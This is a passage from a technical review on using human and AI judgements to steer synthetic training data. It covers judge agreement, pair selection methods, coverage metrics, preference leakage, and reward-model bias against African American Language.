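They also compared Qwen 3 14B's choices with the labels in three datasets. It matched 90% of the labels in one dataset and 71% in another, both labelled by AI judges. On the third, labelled by people, it matched 47%, no better than chance. People agree on that dataset only about 63% of the time, so no judge could do very well, but Qwen did not pick up even the weak pattern in their labels.

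The simplest remedy would be to tell the judge whose view to take. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models, which rated how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. Without such an instruction, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. When instruction-tuned models were told to answer as a Black annotator, their ratings moved further from those of Black annotators, especially for offensiveness.

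Telling the models to answer as a member of a group changed their ratings too much. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts as 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the instruction to answer as a Black person raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, but the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. When models without instruction tuning were given a group's profile, their ratings moved closer to that group's, and this held for every racial and gender group.

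That fits the finding about activations, but when the prompt named no group, instruction-tuned models matched every group better than untuned ones did. Tuning seems to make a model a better judge in general but harder to steer towards a particular group.

### Noisy people and consistent machines

Consistency is an advantage of AI judges, since people get tired, misread instructions and disagree about what "helpful" means. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, the AI judge's individual votes matched its own majority vote 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summarization.

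But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Adding votes helps when the voters' errors are independent. Suppose each member of a community picks the answer the community prefers 65% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five people will be right 76% of the time, and a majority of 11 will be right 85% of the time. If an AI judge is biased against a dialect, asking it 32 times averages out its random variation but leaves the bias.

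At the estimated $1.30 per judgement, asking eleven people about a pair would cost about $14. The labels in *CuBEs* cost slightly more, about $1.63 each, with hourly pay ranging from $5 in India to $15 in Germany and Canada. At these prices, a developer can't afford to have people judge every pair.

Human judgements are worth paying for when people know something the AI judge doesn't. For example, the pathologist's verdicts on bone-marrow cells beat automatic feedback. Human judgements are also worth paying for when a developer needs to know whether a community is divided, which the repeated judgements in Community Alignment can show. There is much less reason to pay a hundred times as much for human judgements of general helpfulness in English.

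### Choosing which pairs to judge

If judgements are scarce, a developer can choose the pairs from which the student will learn most. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of doing this. For each prompt, 30 models write an answer, and a reward model predicts each answer's score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The system picks two answers, a judge compares them, and the reward model learns from the result before the next batch.

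One might expect the most uncertain comparison to be the most informative. The researchers found that it is better to look for a large difference in quality. Let $r_j$ be the predicted score of answer $j$ and $u_j$ the margin of uncertainty around it. One of their methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the highest value of

$$\sigma\big((r_j + u_j) - (r_k - u_k)\big),$$

which is the probability that $j$ beats $k$ if $j$ is as good, and $k$ as bad, as the margins allow.

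Suppose answer A has a score of 2 ± 0.5, B has 0 ± 0.5, and C has 2 ± 1.5. The most uncertain comparison is A against C, because either could easily be the better answer. DeltaUCB instead picks C against B, because C might be excellent and B is probably poor.

The table shows how many points each method added to a model's average on four benchmarks after DPO, and to the score of a separately trained reward model. Another new method, DRTS, draws a random score for each answer from its uncertainty range and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

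| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two new methods produced better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Two similar answers probably teach a model little because the preferred one is hardly better than the other.

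An AI judge supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show that the same savings apply to human judgements. The last row also weakens the case for buying judgements of any kind. Assuming that a large model's responses are better than a small one's, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, gave the best fine-tuned model without any comparisons. But it gave by far the worst reward model, and it did much less well with two other training methods. The assumption would also be a poor guide for a dialect that both models write badly.

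### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also look for the people whose preferences the AI gets wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had a small model predict the probability $p$ that a given person prefers the first of two answers. Three larger models made the same prediction, and their average is $\mu$. If the larger models are right, the expected squared error of the small model's prediction is

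$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2.$$

If both predictions are 80%, $s$ is 0.16. If the small model predicts 80% and the larger ones 30%, $s$ is 0.46, so the developer should ask that person first. The method can also give extra weight to people whose AI labels have been the least accurate so far.

Obtaining 20% of the labels this way closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on the correct labels. Choosing the cases where the small model was least certain closed 40% to 49%. The extra weight for badly represented people contributed little. In the two datasets where the researchers varied the weights, the trained models' scores changed by at most 0.13 percentage points.

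The "people" in this experiment were simulated, and their synthetic preferences may be easier for other AI models to predict than real ones. In a small check, 13 human raters ranked answers written for these simulated people. Models trained on the selected labels had an average rank of 2.30, about the same as models trained on all the correct labels (2.31) and better than models trained on randomly selected labels (2.75). The method would fail if all the models made the same mistake about a group, because their predictions would agree, $s$ would be low, and the developer would not ask for the correct labels.

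### Making each human label go further

Another approach is to copy one human label onto many similar examples. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, used it to train a detector for health advice in AI-written text:

1. A language model reads an existing text and writes a question that the text could answer.
2. The model answers that question, which produces a new text in the style of AI output.
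3. An existing classifier sorts the new texts by predicted label, and a program groups similar ones into clusters.
4. A person labels the text at the centre of each cluster, and every other text in the cluster gets the same label.

With the default of 20 clusters, this method labelled three sets of about 2,700 to 9,900 texts each. When the researchers checked two random texts per cluster, 87.5%, 90% and 100% of the labels in the three sets were correct. The finished detector was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the far larger GPT-4o.

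The method can mislabel rare cases. If a cluster of 200 texts includes five in a dialect, the person will probably see a standard text, and the dialect texts will get the same label. A developer could reduce this risk by using more clusters or by also checking the texts furthest from each cluster's centre.

Galatolo and Beloucif extended human labels differently, using up to 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They then used the probe to label about 50,000 more pairs. Students trained on the probe's labels clearly beat students trained directly on the 500 pairs for two of five models, and the other three comparisons were close. Students trained directly on human labels needed between 1,000 and 2,500 of them to match the students trained on the probe's labels.

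They also tried this on PRISM. In most configurations, students trained with the probe matched or beat those trained on all the human labels, but that test measured how closely the students' answers resembled the preferred ones. An AI judge scored the main comparisons, and the researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with their argument against such judges.

### Adding a little human data

The failure of mixing in *Human or Synthetic?* seems to contradict an earlier result. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) trained models to check facts and answer questions about a text, using eight datasets. They kept the number of examples fixed and gradually replaced human-written examples with synthetic ones from GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% did little harm on almost all the datasets, but replacing the last 10% made performance drop sharply. Including just 125 human examples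 in a set of 5,000 reliably gave better results than using purely synthetic data. The pattern held in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, although the amount of human data needed may differ between languages.

The two experiments added different kinds of human data. Ashok and May added complete examples written by people and tested the models against known answers. Banerjee and colleagues added large numbers of human preference labels, and they leave open whether a small, targeted set would do better. The order of training may matter too. When Cheng and colleagues trained their detector on real and synthetic texts together, it was right 80.6% of the time, slightly less than with either source alone. They got their best result by training it first on a mixture and then on synthetic health texts.

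Whether a little human data is worth its price depends on the task. Ashok and May estimated how many extra synthetic examples would help as much as 200 human ones. The median was 237 for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, about 17,000 for WANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and about 37,000 for questions about fairy tales. At the prices in *Human or Synthetic?*, 200 human examples cost as much as 13,400 to 25,500 synthetic ones. Synthetic data would then be cheaper for FEVER and human data for the fairy tales, with WANLI near the break-even point. But writing an example takes a person longer than choosing between two answers, so the real break-even point probably favours synthetic data more.

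## How can one tell whether the steering worked?

After collecting judgements, a developer still needs to know whether they improved the data. The developer can check whether the examples look good, whether they cover the cases that were missing, and whether a student model trained on them does better on real examples of those cases. These checks can give conflicting results. In the image experiments by Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, the pictures that scored worst on standard measures of coverage produced the best classifier.

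### Good-looking data can be poor training data

The mismatch can also occur in the opposite direction. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each made 100,000 pictures of 200 classes, such as goldfish and backpacks, from prompts that contained only the class name. The researchers trained a classifier on each set, then tested it on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs. The table gives results for five of the generators.

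| Generator | Year | Accuracy on the generator's own pictures | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 83.2% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 94.6% | 38.9% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 97.9% | 9.9% |

A classifier trained on real photographs scored 73.0%. Newer generators follow prompts better, but their pictures tended to make worse training data. Qwen-Image's pictures were the least useful dataset in the study, yet a classifier trained on them would score 97.9% on a test set held out from the same pictures.

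Each picture was easy to recognise, but pictures of the same class were too alike, often showing the object centred against a plain or blurred background. More detailed prompts helped considerably, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues based them on real photographs of each class, which a developer trying to fill a gap may not have.

### How much of the gap did the student close?

Testing the student on real tasks avoids this trap, but it is hard to tell from raw scores whether a gain of, say, five points is large. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) defined a measure called performance gap recovered for its benchmark, AgoraBench. It expresses the student's improvement over a base model as a share of a reference model's improvement over the same base. Here the base was Llama 3.1 8B before instruction training, and the reference was Meta's own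 instruction-trained version. A student that ends up worse than the base gets a negative score. Miranda and colleagues later used this measure to score generators for different languages.

Suppose the base scores 40 and the reference 60. A student that scores 55 has recovered 75% of the gap. Now suppose that 5% of the test questions are in a dialect, and that the base and reference scores on these are also 40 and 60. If the student scores only 42 on them, it has recovered 10% of the gap for dialect speakers. Had it learned nothing about the dialect, its overall score would have been 54.9 instead of 55, so the average is almost useless for telling whether the data helped the group it was meant to help.

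In AgoraBench, for example, when GPT-4o rewrote existing training examples to improve them, the student models recovered 6.7% of the gap on average. That average combines gains of 21.9% in mathematics and 7.1% in following instructions with a loss of 8.8% in programming.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the quality of the data predicted the student's improvement. They gave six generators the same prompts and starting examples and had each write 10,000 new examples per subject. The table shows GPT-4o's average rating of the answers, from 1 to 5, followed by the gap recovered.

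| Generator | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.72 / 20.6% | 3.95 / 73.6% | 4.42 / 46.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.96 / 16.1% | 3.96 / 41.9% | 4.35 / 18.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.39 / 8.9% | 4.03 / 23.4% | 4.34 / 40.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 / 10.4% | 3.74 / 12.6% | 4.13 / 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.97 / 9.6% | 3.59 / 58.7% | 4.12 / 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.99 / 6.5% | 2.51 / 55.7% | 3.82 / 6.2% |

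In mathematics and instruction following, better-rated data generally produced better students. The correlation, calculated from these averages, is about 0.78 for both, but in programming it is −0.25. The smallest Llama model's code got by far the lowest rating and recovered 55.7% of the gap, while Claude's got the highest and recovered 23.4%. Six generators are too few for precise correlations, but the programming results are a clear reason not to choose data by its rating alone.

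Combining several measures helped only moderately. The researchers condensed ratings, difficulty, diversity and other measures into five components, which together explained about a third of the variation in gap recovered ($R^2$ of 0.325). The paper's figure of 93.4% seems to describe how well the five components summarise the original measures, not how well they predict a student's improvement.

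### Does the data cover the real cases?

Coverage can be measured without training a student, provided the developer has real examples to compare with. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, describe the usual approach. A model turns every real and synthetic example into a point, with similar examples close together. Around each real point, the method draws a ball that reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Three measures follow:

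- **Precision** is the share of synthetic points that fall inside at least one real ball. It is high when the synthetic examples look realistic.
- **Recall** is the share of real points that fall inside at least one ball drawn in the same way around the synthetic points.
- **Coverage** is the share of real balls that contain at least one synthetic point.

Recall and coverage both aim to measure variety, but strange outputs can inflate recall. Recall draws balls around synthetic texts, and a bizarre text far from its neighbours gets a huge ball, which may contain real texts unlike anything in the synthetic set. Coverage avoids this by drawing balls only around real examples. With $k = 5$ and large samples of equal size, even a perfect generator scores about 97% on coverage, because some balls stay empty by chance.

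Coverage has its own blind spot, which is that one synthetic example fills a ball as well as fifty do. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give partial credit instead. If real ball $i$ contains $n_i$ synthetic points, it contributes

$$\min\left(\frac{n_i}{k},\, 1\right).$$

When $k$ is 5, a ball with one synthetic point counts as 0.2 instead of 1. Salvy and colleagues then rescale the average so that a score of 0.8 means the data covers the real cases as well as a mixture of 80% good samples and 20% useless ones.

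Neither version reliably shows when a small group is missing. If 20 of 1,000 real texts are in a dialect and the synthetic set contains none, coverage can still reach about 95%, against 97% for a perfect set. A developer should therefore calculate coverage for the dialect texts separately. This requires more than five dialect texts, because otherwise the ball around each one must extend to a standard text to include five neighbours, and a standard synthetic text could then count as covering the dialect.

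The result also depends on the model that places the points. Naeem and colleagues found that models trained on everyday photographs gave misleading results for handwritten digits and images of sound. A language model trained mainly on standard text might likewise place a dialect sentence beside its standard translation, so both would seem covered even if the data contained only one of them.

*Position* (2025) ran simple checks on the existing measures of realism and variety, and every measure failed many of the checks. The measures can also move in opposite directions. *SynAE* (2026), which evaluates synthetic tasks for AI agents, found in one test that showing the generator three examples instead of one raised precision and lowered recall. These scores are useful for finding gaps, but they can't show whether the data will help a student.

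### Watching a student learn from the data

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) uses a newer method, which records the probability a student assigns to each example's correct answer at successive points in training. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. A third measure, correctness, is how often the student's top answer was right.

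If the probabilities for a text are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97, its confidence is 0.94 and its variability 0.03, so it is easy. If they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, confidence is 0.5 and variability 0.24, so it is ambiguous. If they stay low throughout, confidence is low and the text is hard.

The researchers applied this to synthetic and human-written data for tasks such as judging sentiment and analysing grammar. Synthetic texts for sentiment and emotion were mostly easier to learn than human ones. The researchers tried four kinds of prompt, including one that asked for ambiguous examples, but none changed the pattern consistently. A developer who asks for harder cases therefore shouldn't assume the generator has supplied them.

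They also trained students on selected thirds of each dataset, with a random third as a control. The table shows how accurately the students sorted reviews into five levels of sentiment, for data written by Gemma 3 12B and by people. The students trained on film reviews, so the Yelp reviews of businesses test whether the learning carries over.

| Training data and test | All data | Random third | Highest confidence | Highest correctness |
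|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, film reviews | 38.3% | 38.7% | 19.9% | 42.4% |
| Gemma, Yelp reviews | 44.1% | 46.3% | 23.0% | 47.6% |
| People, film reviews | 58.1% | 54.2% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| People, Yelp reviews | 57.1% | 56.6% | 57.3% | 58.9% |

The student learned almost as much from the easiest third of the human data as from the whole set, but when trained on the easiest third of Gemma's data, it scored near the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common levels. So "easy" seems to mean something different in the two datasets, perhaps because the easiest synthetic texts are stereotypes.

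The other results in the table need to be compared with those from a random third of the data. On film reviews, selecting for correctness scored 3.7 points higher than random selection with Gemma's data, but 1.5 points lower with Qwen 3's. On emotion recognition, it scored 10.5 points higher with Qwen 3's data. A developer who tried only one generator and one task could therefore conclude either that selecting for correctness helps or that it hurts. The best synthetic result for film reviews, 43.0% with all the data from another model, was well below the 54.2% from a random third of the human data.

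The method doesn't show why an example is hard. A dialect text and a standard text with the wrong label may both have low confidence, so keeping the examples with the highest correctness could remove the cases the developer wanted. An example's difficulty also depends on the student model. When Lago and colleagues switched to a different one, some synthetic examples became easier and others harder, and these changes were more lopsided than those for human examples.

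### When the judge is related to the generator

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers ask an AI judge to compare student models. The judge is often the same model that wrote or selected a student's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives that student an unfair advantage.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were trained separately on each set of answers, which produced six student models. The three generators then judged the students against one another on 1,305 questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

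Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$, and $\bar W_i$ the average of the win rates that the student gets from its own generator and from the rival one. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

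For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, each had a win rate of about 62% when its own generator judged and 38% when the other did. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, and Qwen students showed the same pattern. The score measures only how much two judges disagree, so a score near zero doesn't prove that they are fair. If GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, they could both favour the same student.

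The researchers then varied the relationship between judge and generator, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge and generator are the same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
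| Same family but another series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

A generator trained on the judge's answers thus passed on nearly all of the advantage. This is awkward for developers because companies rarely disclose which models' outputs they trained on. The score in the last row may be low partly because weaker judges make noisier choices.

When the researchers used the related model only to choose between answers that other models had written, and trained the student on those choices with DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. Leakage through preferences alone therefore seems much smaller than leakage through text, at least in this experiment. Leakage was largest for the smallest students and grew with the share of related synthetic data. It was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on more subjective tasks, such as writing.

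The judges could hardly recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students had learned recognisable patterns. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so judges seem to reward familiar style as well as content.

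The best correction used a separate set of examples to estimate a judge's bias and adjust its scores. On comparisons that people had already judged, this cut GPT-4's bias towards its students from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help.

The effect isn't universal. *PADMÉ* (2026) tested how accurately three models judged AI agents' work, including some of their own. One was 9.1 points more accurate on its own work, one was about equally accurate and one was 15.7 points less accurate. But accuracy on a model's own work is not the same as favouritism towards its students. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating a related model's approval as independent confirmation. In *CHIMERA* (2026), for instance, two AI judges rated AI-written problems above human-curated ones, but each judge came from the same developer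 as one of the generators.

### Learning the labels is not agreeing with people

Another circular test checks whether a model has learned the preferences used to train it. Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) show in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* that passing such a test can mean little. They wanted models that answer survey questions as people in a given country might, so that researchers could try out questions before paying for a real survey.

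The study started with published country averages for six traits, including trust, patience and risk taking. AI models wrote 658 everyday dilemmas, each with one response that showed more of a trait and one that showed less. The response showing more of the trait was preferred for countries that scored at or above the world average on it, and the other response was preferred for the rest. The study then used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 16 countries.

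Nobody in those countries judged any of the pairs, and the labels were crude. The United States is at or above average on all six traits and Mexico is below average on all six, so their training labels were exact opposites. Mexico and Russia had identical labels.

On pairs held back from training, the models gave the "preferred" response the higher probability 81.9% of the time. The researchers then asked the models questions about trust from the World Values Survey without naming a country. The models' trust scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the averages used to set the labels, so what the models learned from the labels carried over to new questions.

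The correlation with actual answers from people in those countries was 0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.77, so we can't tell from these data whether the models agreed with people at all. For risk taking, the correlation was 0.52 with the original averages and −0.04 with people's answers.

The models may not be the only cause of the poor results. On trust, the human answers correlated at only 0.39 with the original averages, and the interval again included zero. The two surveys may measure different things, in which case a model that learned the first perfectly would still fail to match the second.

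Different tests also favoured different models. The original Llama, told only the name of the country, came closer to the spread of human answers than the trained versions did without the name (an average distance of 0.369 against 0.487, where zero means identical). But its trust scores had no clear relationship with the original averages. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues caution that the runs weren't perfectly matched, and propose a blinded pilot with real respondents as the next step.

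The same problem can arise with a dialect. A generator may fully learn a reward model's preferences and score well on held-out pairs labelled by that model, while speakers of the dialect find the output odd. Detecting this requires new judgements from speakers or real texts they have written.

### Designing a sound test

Suppose a developer wants a model to sort customer messages written in a dialect. The generator writes eight candidates for each request, and a speaker of the dialect picks the best. A fair test compares at least three students that start from the same base model:

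1. One trains on the speaker's choices.
2. One trains on a random candidate from each set of eight.
3. One trains on whatever the same total budget would buy without the speaker's judgements, such as more synthetic messages or some real ones.

The generator, requests and dataset size are the same for the first two students, so the difference between them shows what the judgements added. The third student shows whether the judgements were worth their cost.

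Which data generator looks better can depend on whether the comparison holds the number of examples or the budget equal. In AgoraBench, 10,000 examples from GPT-4o beat 10,000 from GPT-4o mini in mathematics and instruction following, but 50,000 from GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o's 10,000 in both, at less than a third of the cost. A fair comparison also needs equally careful prompts for the method and the control. Prompts that a researcher wrote in under ten minutes recovered about four percentage points less of the performance gap than ones refined for over two hours, which is enough to make a mediocre method look good against a control whose prompts got less attention.

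The test messages should come from real speakers of the dialect, and the developer should keep them out of every earlier step, including the reference data for any measured reward. The developer should also check that the generator hasn't copied them. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) proposes measuring this with authenticity, the share of synthetic examples that are new rather than copies of training data. If the developer has real messages but no labels, *SynQuE* (2025) offers a partial substitute for a labelled test. One language model describes how the real and synthetic texts differ, and another uses the description to try to tell them apart. The more often the second model fails, the better the synthetic set scores. This score can help the developer choose between datasets, but it can't show that a student has improved.

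Sorting messages has right answers, so it needs no judge. For open-ended replies, the developer should use a judge from a different family than the generator and the feedback source, and have speakers check a sample of its choices. Judges that do well on machine-written text may struggle with what people write. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a substantial gap between how well AI judges assessed synthetic solutions and how well they assessed real students' mathematical reasoning.

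The developer should report results for the dialect separately and test on enough messages to support them. If a student sorts 40% of 100 messages correctly, the standard error is about five points, so a rise to 42% could easily be chance. Detecting a difference that small between two students would take roughly 5,000 messages if their errors were independent, and somewhat fewer if both tend to fail on the same ones. Few dialects have a test set that large, so a developer may be able to detect only big improvements. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the score varies by chance from run to run. The developer should also report the score on standard messages, since a student that improves on the dialect may get worse on them.

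## How do the biases of the feedback source get into the data?

When a student model fails on dialect messages, the cause may be a bias in the judge that chose its training data. Some biases show up in a judge's scores, so a developer can measure them before generating a dataset. Other biases result in training examples that look ordinary to a reader.

### Lower scores for a dialect

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 reward models treat it the same way as mainstream American English. They took 1,843 requests from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each request with a better and a worse answer. They then used rule-based software to rewrite the requests and answers in the dialect. An unbiased reward model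 would pick the better answer equally often in both versions.

All 17 models chose correctly less often on the dialect version, by 1 to 7 percentage points. Average accuracy fell from 78% in mainstream English to about 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model gave a refusal the higher score when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but favored an answer that supplied a PIN when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

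Errors like these lower the quality of dialect data but not the amount, which a second bias would reduce. When the request was in African American Language, all 17 models tended to score a mainstream answer above the same answer in the dialect. The median effect size was 0.55, not much smaller than the 0.62 for requests in mainstream English. If 0.55 is the average difference in scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences, and the differences follow a bell curve, the mainstream answer scores higher about 71% of the time. A developer who generated one answer in each variety and kept the higher-scoring one would then reduce the dialect's share from 50% to 29%.

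Awkward translations may explain part of this. Speakers of the dialect rated similar output from the software 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues therefore also scored 2,365 texts that people had produced in the dialect, mostly tweets, against mainstream versions written by people. Nine models scored the dialect texts higher, six scored them lower, and two showed no clear difference. This test isn't conclusive either, because reward models normally score an answer to a request, and these texts had no request.

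### Why a fixed correction fails

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that the bias against dialect texts is too unstable to correct by adding a bonus to every dialect text's score. Elle gave ten reward models about 300 reasoning problems in each of four areas. Each problem appeared in both varieties, with the same correct answer. The table shows how much higher the mainstream version scored on average.

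| Type of problem | Advantage of the mainstream version |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The effects were small, and the mathematics result could be chance, but every model favoured mainstream English on some types of problem and the dialect on others. Adding the average of the four gaps, 0.06, to every dialect score would leave most of the gap for algorithms and widen the dialect's advantage in planning from 0.14 to 0.20. For one developer's 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the direction also changed after instruction tuning, from a gap of 0.41 in favour of mainstream English to 0.19 in favour of the dialect.

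Rewarding dialect words wouldn't help either. Elle had the models score single words and word fragments as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in meaning. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the models simply penalise certain words, and suggests that the bias depends on how a whole passage reads.

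The two studies disagree partly because they varied different things. Elle changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed, while Mire and colleagues also compared answers in different dialects to the same request. Best-of-$k$ selection compares answers to one request, so the results from Mire and colleagues are more relevant to it. Elle's results matter more when a developer ranks a whole pool of examples and keeps the top ones, since a good answer can then be discarded because of how someone phrased the question.

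A bonus also can't fix a judge's lower accuracy on dialect answers. If the judge ranks two of them in the wrong order, adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change that order.

### Auditing the judge with paired texts

Both studies are paired audits, which a developer can run on any judge. The developer writes each example in both varieties, has the judge score both, and compares the scores separately for each task. Since instruction tuning can reverse the bias, every new version of the judge needs a new audit.

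The audit has to be fairly large. Suppose that changing the dialect makes a judge's choice go from right to wrong on 8% of pairs and from wrong to right on 4%. Detecting that four-point drop in accuracy with 80% probability takes about 580 pairs per task. Software can produce them cheaply, but the naturalness ratings are a reason to have speakers of the dialect write or check at least some of them.

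Mire and colleagues stress that speakers also need to say what they want the data to contain. They cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable, including on trustworthiness, than one that used standard English. A developer might therefore need dialect in the messages a student model learns to understand but not in the replies it learns to write. People from the group can catch errors when they review the data, as the specialists' review of ArabPref showed.

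These audits show bias in judges, but neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle trained a student on the judges' choices or tested a correction. A consistent bias would probably reach a student, because Shimabucoro and colleagues made their students less toxic by selecting on a score alone. None of these experiments measured how much dialect a student loses because of a biased reward model.

Replacing the judge with data influence, the main alternative to preferences, may not avoid the problem. Optimsyn's estimates, for instance, are higher for examples whose parameter updates point in the same direction as those from the reference data. Elle compared the directions of such updates in nine base models, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two unrelated texts in mainstream English scored 0.57 on average, while the same problem written in mainstream English and in African American Language scored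 only 0.35. If the reference data is all in mainstream English, a dialect example could therefore be rated less useful than an unrelated mainstream one. This is an inference, since Elle didn't calculate data influence.

### Values that come from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the reward model inherits biases from the starting model. They had reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these reward models on the same preferences, starting one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

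The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. On average, the Gemma group's ten top-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama group's included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

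To trace the difference to its source, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. If Gemma gives a word the probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the score is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The second factor, the log ratio, is positive when Llama is more likely than Gemma to use the word. The first factor keeps the score small for words that neither model is likely to use. For example, a word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, but its score is close to zero. For the same question, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size. The models already differed in this way before instruction tuning.

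Preference data narrows the gap, but slowly. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical settings and data. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs, which would cost about $130,000 at the price of human judgements in *Human or Synthetic?*. Even after that many pairs, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

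The experiments used mostly one-word answers and, again, did not include training a student model. If the bias carries over to longer texts, a developer who selects synthetic stories with a Llama-based reward model might end up with more ambitious, solitary characters and fewer who are devoted to their families.

Averaging scores from judges in several model families should help with differences like this. If a Llama-based judge scores a story about independence 0.4 too high and a Gemma-based judge scores it 0.4 too low, their average is right. Averaging doesn't remove biases the judges share, so when both score dialect 0.5 too low, the average is also 0.5 too low. A paired audit would be needed to find these shared biases. Christian and colleagues didn't test such a panel.

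### Judges that prefer machine-written text

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that a judge choosing the best examples from a mix of human-written and synthetic ones may rarely pick the human ones. Two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries of 100 news articles, seeing each pair in both orders. Each article had one summary by a person and four by different language models, one of which was the judge itself.

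The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the judges on answers to general questions and repeated the test. The answers were written by people, by one Llama model or by several models. In the table, self-preference is the judge's average score for its own summaries minus its average for others, so zero means no preference. The last two columns give the judge's average probability of choosing the human summary over a machine one, calculated from the published scores. Ranges cover data from generators of different sizes.

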